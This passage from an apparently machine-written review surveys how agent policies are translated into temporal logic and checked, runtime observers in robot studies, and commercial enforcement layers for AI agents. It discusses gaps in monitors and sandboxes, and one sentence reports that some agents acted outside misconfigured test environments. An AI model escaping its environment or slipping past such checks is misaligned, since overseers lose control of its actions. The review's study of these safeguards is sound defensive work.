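| GPT-4o, no examples | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
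| NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |

GPT-4o wrote grammatical formulas 67.4% of the time without examples and 78.2% with five, so syntax explains only a small part of its failures. The main problem was grounding, because the general-purpose models often used names that didn't match the context or invented new ones. Lang2LTL, a specialised translator, did badly in this unfamiliar domain. It produced formulas suited to robot navigation, such as visiting several places in order, and couldn't represent the nested conditions in these requirements.

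Both general-purpose models are old, so 15% is probably too pessimistic for current ones, but the pattern of difficulty may last longer. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models failed more often on formulas that were larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed bigger automata. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor of failure. Short rules can therefore be hard to translate, and developers deciding which translations to review most carefully should look at the formula as well as the sentence.

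Models must find the rules in a document before they can formalise them, and newer models still struggle with this step. *RuleTrek* (2026) tested 11 models on documents from six domains. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at identifying the applicable rules and how they depend on one another, with 62.47%, only about two points above the older GPT-5.5 at 60.20%. Models often missed or misidentified details, such as firewall and remote-access controls in a cybersecurity task, or the separate rules for each travel pace in a game.

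*RuleTrek* also gave the models a verified set of rules to apply, and the best score was only 60.43%. This supports having a program apply the rules, since a program follows a correct formula exactly if it has the facts.

### How errors add up across a policy

Even an accurate translator can get a policy wrong if the policy contains many rules. Suppose each translation is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that ten are all right is

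0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a model translated each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 15% chance of correctly translating all 37 customer service rules that Xiao and colleagues wrote by hand. To have a 95% chance of translating all the rules in a set of ten correctly, it would need to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

A model's errors probably aren't independent. If it mistranslates "before", it may get every rule with that word wrong. Without assuming independence, the chance that all ten rules are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The harm from a faulty rule also ranges from none to exposing every customer's records.

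Splitting a complicated rule into simple ones helps only if the model translates each simple rule accurately enough. If it has a 95% chance of translating each of three rules correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 86% of the time. That is better than an 80% chance of translating the original rule correctly, but worse than a 90% chance.

### Ways to check a translation

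Restricted templates are the most reliable way to prevent syntax errors, because the model only fills in fields, and ordinary software builds the formula from them. If the model must also choose each symbol from a fixed list, it can't invent names. In robot tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o made no mistakes with such a template, though it sometimes asked for clarification. But a model can still choose the wrong item from the list, and a rule that doesn't fit the template, such as one outside MetaAct's six types, gets left out or distorted.

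Translating the formula back into English lets people who can't read logic check its meaning. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) does something similar with 15 requirements from real software documents. It prompts the model to match each phrase of the requirement to a part of the formula. This should make a dropped condition easier to spot, but there is little measured evidence that readers catch more errors this way. The model's explanation could also describe the intended formula rather than the one it wrote. A separate program that turns each operator into fixed English wording would avoid this, although the result might be awkward to read.

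Test traces check what a formula does. Three short sessions are enough to expose the faulty authentication rule in the first table:

- *Read, then authenticate* should fail, but the faulty formula accepts it.
- *Authenticate, then read* should pass, but the faulty formula rejects it.
- *Answer a question about opening hours* should pass, and it does.

A language model can generate many such sessions, but a person should decide which ones ought to pass. If the model that misread the policy also supplies the expected answers, its tests may pass despite the mistake.

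*AutoSpec* (2026) gives the best evidence for using labelled cases. It automatically revises AgentSpec-style rules until they fit cases marked as safe or unsafe. In the code tests, rules designed by experts caught 97.4% of the unsafe cases but raised 31 false alarms, while AutoSpec's rules caught all the unsafe cases with two false alarms. In household tasks, the experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe cases, for an F1 score of about 0.49, compared with 0.933 for AutoSpec's rules. Labelled cases work well for correcting rules that are too broad or too narrow, but they can't reveal a hazard that none of them contains.

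Solver queries cover every session a policy permits, not just a sample. A developer could ask whether any permitted session has a read before the first authentication. With the faulty formula, the solver would return "read, then authenticate" as a counterexample. A solver can also compare two translations of the same rule and find a session that one permits and the other forbids, but this comparison would miss an error that appears in both.

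NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, includes a policy prover. An OpenShell policy can let an agent read data through a service but not change it. The operator defines a boundary, and the prover uses formal logic to check whether the permissions stay inside it, including any access that service providers contribute. This account comes from NVIDIA's product description, which isn't evidence of how many faulty policies the prover catches. The prover checks a model of the permissions, so it would miss any access route the model leaves out. The operator's boundary can also contain the same errors as the policy.

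Tests with agents support human review most strongly, since the Safety Chip's agent finished more household tasks when experts had checked the formulas. *AIR* also recommends that people check and correct generated rules, but doesn't test how much this helps. If reviewers caught four out of five errors in the ten-rule example, each rule would be right 99% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time.

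Reviewers make mistakes too, as the expert rules in the AutoSpec comparison show. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* calls Agent-C's hand-written refund rule a faithful translation, although the rule accepts gift cards that don't exist. A reviewer who compared only the general meaning of the policy and the rule could easily miss this error.

Two kinds of error can pass all of these checks. One is a hazard that appears in neither the policy nor the test cases and that no reviewer thinks of. The other is a symbol that has the right definition but the wrong value when the agent runs. For example, if a faulty authentication tool reports success after a mistyped code, the monitor would let the agent read the record even if the template, the English version, the test traces and the solver's answer were all correct. To find that error, the developer has to test the tool itself with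 a wrong code.

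## Observations from deployed systems

Nearly all tests have run in simulators or laboratories, on tasks that researchers chose. In a deployment, people do unplanned things around the system for days or weeks. One enforcement layer for language models, the Grounded Observer, has run in homes and in a school. Commercial agent platforms also have enforcement layers, but available accounts describe what the layers should do more than what they have prevented.

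### How the Grounded Observer works

Ramnauth and colleagues divide the system into a base model, which proposes a reply, and an observer, which checks the reply before the user hears it. Small programs turn the reply and the conversation so far into features, such as the reply's length or the user's frustration. Each rule sets a condition on these features and a tolerance for how far a reply may fall short of it.

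The earlier empathy rule set a minimum score of 0.50 for replies to a frustrated user. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer blocks only replies that score below 0.45. It releases replies that score between 0.45 and 0.50 but can advise the base model to show more empathy next time. If the model doesn't follow the advice, it could keep giving replies that score 0.46. To prevent this, the designer would need another rule that counts repeated shortfalls, which the framework allows because features can cover several turns.

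When the observer rejects a reply, it identifies the broken rule to the base model and requests another reply, up to a fixed number of attempts. The designer can also prepare fallback replies for particular situations. The observer can reject a reply that passes every rule if confidence in its scores is too low.

### Small talk with and without the observer

The observer's first application was small talk, which language models were bad at in 2024 because they kept offering information and help. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers hold 150 text conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. On a scale from 1 (very concise) to 5 (very wordy), the models' replies averaged 4.55 and the volunteers' averaged 1.23. The models also became wordier and less coherent as each conversation went on.

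The observer for this task limits a reply's length, scores its sentiment, counts names and descriptive words, and estimates how well the reply follows from the previous one. It also checks for language close to words such as "help" and "assist". The researchers compared ChatGPT-3.5 with and without this observer in three tests.

| Test | People | Amount of conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
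| Text chat | 3 volunteers | 50 conversations with the observer, compared with 50 earlier ones without it | Replies were closer to human ones in length, tone, specificity and coherence |
| Robot in person | 25 volunteers | 3 conversations with each version, about 40 minutes per person | 23 people praised the replies with the observer; 21 were dissatisfied with those without it |
| Robot on video | 100 online raters | 5 pairs of recordings from the in-person test | The version with the observer scored 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on 10-point scales |

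These comparisons are the best evidence that the observer itself made a difference. The in-person test randomised the order of the two versions. In the text test, people scored the replies, so the enforced rules were not also used to measure success. The video test had 100 raters, but it is weaker than that number suggests because they all watched the same five pairs of recordings.

The main weakness is the baseline, whose prompt was a single sentence telling the model to be a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. The observer gave the model specific feedback about length, tone and other faults, and a prompt containing the same guidance might have closed part of the gap. In their later paper on the framework, Ramnauth and colleagues describe the baseline as prompt-engineered and conclude that prompting wasn't enough, but a one-sentence prompt is a poor test of what prompting can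 do.

The observer also blocked few replies. Of 250 replies in the text test, it sent back 14 and released 106 with advice for later replies. About 88% of its interventions therefore changed the model's instructions without blocking a reply, so the results support continuous feedback more than enforcement. To avoid long pauses, the system chose partly at random when to force a new reply and allowed at most three attempts.

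Delays mattered less than one might expect. When the robot ran without the observer, five people noticed its pauses and found them awkward or slow. With the observer, six people noticed pauses, and all described them positively, for example as thoughtful.

### A week of practice at home

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, used the observer in a training system for autistic adults. The system included Jibo, an 11-inch tabletop robot, with a camera, a computer and its own internet connection. The researchers had the system delivered and never entered anyone's home. Each day, during a period the user chose, the robot held several short conversations and gave feedback after each one, such as suggesting that the user say more about their own hobbies.

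Twenty-five adults aged 18 to 68 took part for about a week, with an average of 8.9 sessions each. They started 34% of conversations in their first session and 64% in their last. Eye contact rose from 24% of turns to 51%, and every participant improved on both measures.

The study had no control group, so these gains cannot be attributed to the training, let alone to the observer. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity or novelty could explain the gains, and they avoid strong claims about efficacy. The robot also waited progressively longer for the user to speak first, which could have raised the share of conversations that users started even if their skills hadn't changed.

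The observer's own records say more about its effect. The table covers the robot's 9,870 replies.

| Attempt | Replies the observer sent back | Share of all replies | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 6,415 | 65% | Too long or too specific |
| First rewrite | 2,072 | 21% | Incoherent or too long |
| Second rewrite | 98 | 1% | Too long |

About a third of the first rewrites failed, often because the model had shortened the reply so much that it no longer made sense. About 5% of the second rewrites failed. The observer brought most replies within its own limits, since the original replies show what the model would otherwise have said. The counts don't measure whether people would judge the final replies to be better or whether the replies helped anyone learn.

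The robot's turns grew longer from session to session, despite the rule on length. This may be harmless, because users' turns grew longer too. But a fixed limit on each reply can't prevent a gradual increase below that limit, and gradual drift is one of the problems the framework is meant to solve.

The observer could not catch some failures. When one man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot asked him about cheeses. Eight other users had similar difficulties. A question about cheese is presumably short, cheerful and related to what the user just said, so it would satisfy the rules for small talk. Speech recognition also struggled with some participants' irregular pauses and intonation, and the observer relies on the transcript and can't tell when it is wrong. The gaze software sometimes mistook a face on television or in a mirror for the user.

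The rules didn't always suit the users. The system also applied them to users' replies to decide what feedback to give, and it flagged 1,223 replies as too specific. The researchers interpret the increase in such replies as a sign that people felt comfortable enough for deeper conversations. Some users talked about bullying at work or the loss of a relative. The system therefore recorded some of the conversations that users may have valued most as violations.

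A separate check determined whether the robot should speak at all. If the robot detected two or more people and live conversation rather than a television, it skipped the planned session. Ramnauth and colleagues later wrote that the most important safety behaviour in the home was often inaction. The home study doesn't report how often the robot skipped a session or interrupted people by mistake, so it gives no measure of how well the check worked.

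### De-escalation in schools

RESET, the observer's third application, is a robot for the rooms where schools take children who are too upset to stay in class. It greets the child and offers small talk, breathing exercises, drawing or storytelling. Its purpose is to help the child calm down and return to class sooner, so keeping the child engaged for longer would work against that purpose.

Ramnauth and colleagues gave each of the robot's activities its own observer and rules, and added a higher-level observer to choose between activities. For example, if a child keeps returning to one upsetting subject, the higher-level observer can switch from conversation to a breathing activity. Most of the robot's lines came from templates, so the observers mainly controlled when it spoke, stopped or changed activity. Separating the two levels of observer helps engineers locate faults, because they can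 check the choice of activity separately from how well the robot carried it out.

Rules that work in ordinary conversation can do harm when a child is distressed. Open questions that suit a calm child may overwhelm a distressed one. The robot also sometimes had to interrupt or end a conversation. Delays were riskier than in the small-talk study, since a distressed child may take a late reply as a sign that the robot isn't listening.

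The robot worked autonomously for a month at a school for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy*, a research poster by Ramnauth, places the deployment in New York City public schools. Neither account gives the number of children, a comparison condition or any outcomes, and the framework paper refers readers to an earlier conference paper for the results. The two accounts show that layered observers can run in a working school, but not that children calmed down faster or that the observers contributed to any such effect.

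### Enforcement layers in commercial platforms

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, is now part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches new AI safety program*, NVIDIA describes OpenShell as a "secure runtime boundary" in software. The platform adds Sentry, a watchdog that runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor for networking and security tasks. Using a separate processor follows the runtime assurance principle of keeping a monitor independent of the system it monitors, since a fault in the agent's software shouldn't then disable the watchdog.

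NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds. This doesn't show how long Sentry takes to notice a problem, how many problems it misses or how often it stops harmless work. Stopping an agent quickly is also little use if it has already sent a harmful email. TechRadar reports in one place that more than 100 customers have agreed to work with the platform's principles, and in another that they already use its safeguards. Even if customers already use the safeguards, their adoption doesn't show that the safeguards make agents safer.

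AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside misconfigured test environments. Telling a model to stay within a limit doesn't make its environment enforce that limit. NVIDIA cited recent security incidents when it launched its platform. The case for a boundary outside the model is strong, but the incidents don't show how well any particular product would have prevented them.

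Other commercial layers work at different points. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. NeMo Guardrails, another NVIDIA product, lets developers specify how a conversation may proceed and check the model's inputs and outputs. Guardrails AI's library checks outputs against a declared format and can repair them. Ramnauth and colleagues note that many such checks are themselves trained models that make mistakes, and that stacking them adds delay. They describe the industry's assurances as mainly empirical.

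The table separates what developers say some of these layers do from the figures that would show whether they work.

| Layer | Stated design | Figures needed to judge its effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Enforces technical limits that an agent can't simply ignore | Share of forbidden actions stopped and of permitted actions blocked |
| Sentry | Quarantines or stops an agent from separate hardware | Time from the start of a harmful action to the stop, and number of false stops |
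| Codex sandbox | Limits the shell tool's access to files and the network | Harmful actions stopped in the shell, and those that went through other tools |

The number of actions a safety layer blocks isn't enough to determine what share of harmful actions it catches. Suppose a company reports that its layer blocked 1,000 actions in a month. If 900 of these were legitimate and the layer missed 400 harmful actions, it caught only 100 of 500 harmful actions, or 20%. If 100 were legitimate and it missed 100 harmful ones, it caught 900 of 1,000, or 90%.

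### What a deployment can reveal

Benchmarks cover only the failures their designers anticipated, and few designers would have anticipated a cat called Cheddar or a face in a mirror. Deployments also reveal changes that take days to appear. In the home study, 85% of the overly specific user replies came after the first three sessions, so a single laboratory session would have missed most of them.

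Someone still has to look for the failures. None of the participants mentioned the speech and gaze errors in their interviews. The researchers found them while correcting transcripts and reviewing recordings. A company that relies on user complaints could miss such errors, and so could an observer that works from the faulty transcript.

Even studies with detailed logs can report totals inconsistently. The home study gives 9,870 as both the number of robot replies and the number of user replies. It also reports that the 2,421 user replies flagged as too long made up 21% of the total, but they are about 25% of 9,870. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but readers can't resolve them without the underlying data.

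Field studies can include control conditions, at least for rules about style. A home robot could switch the observer's interventions on and off at random between sessions, as the small-talk researchers did between conversations. When they are off, the observer could still record which replies it would have rejected. Switching them off would be harder to justify for rules that protect a vulnerable person from harm. For those rules, researchers could compare two versions of the observer, or compare it with a simpler safeguard.

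Independent reporting is also missing. The team that designed the Grounded Observer ran and reported all three applications, and NVIDIA's claims are about a product it sells. For the home study, outside raters could compare the replies that the observer rejected with their replacements, without knowing which was which. If they saw no improvement, the robot would have rewritten nearly two-thirds of its replies for little benefit.
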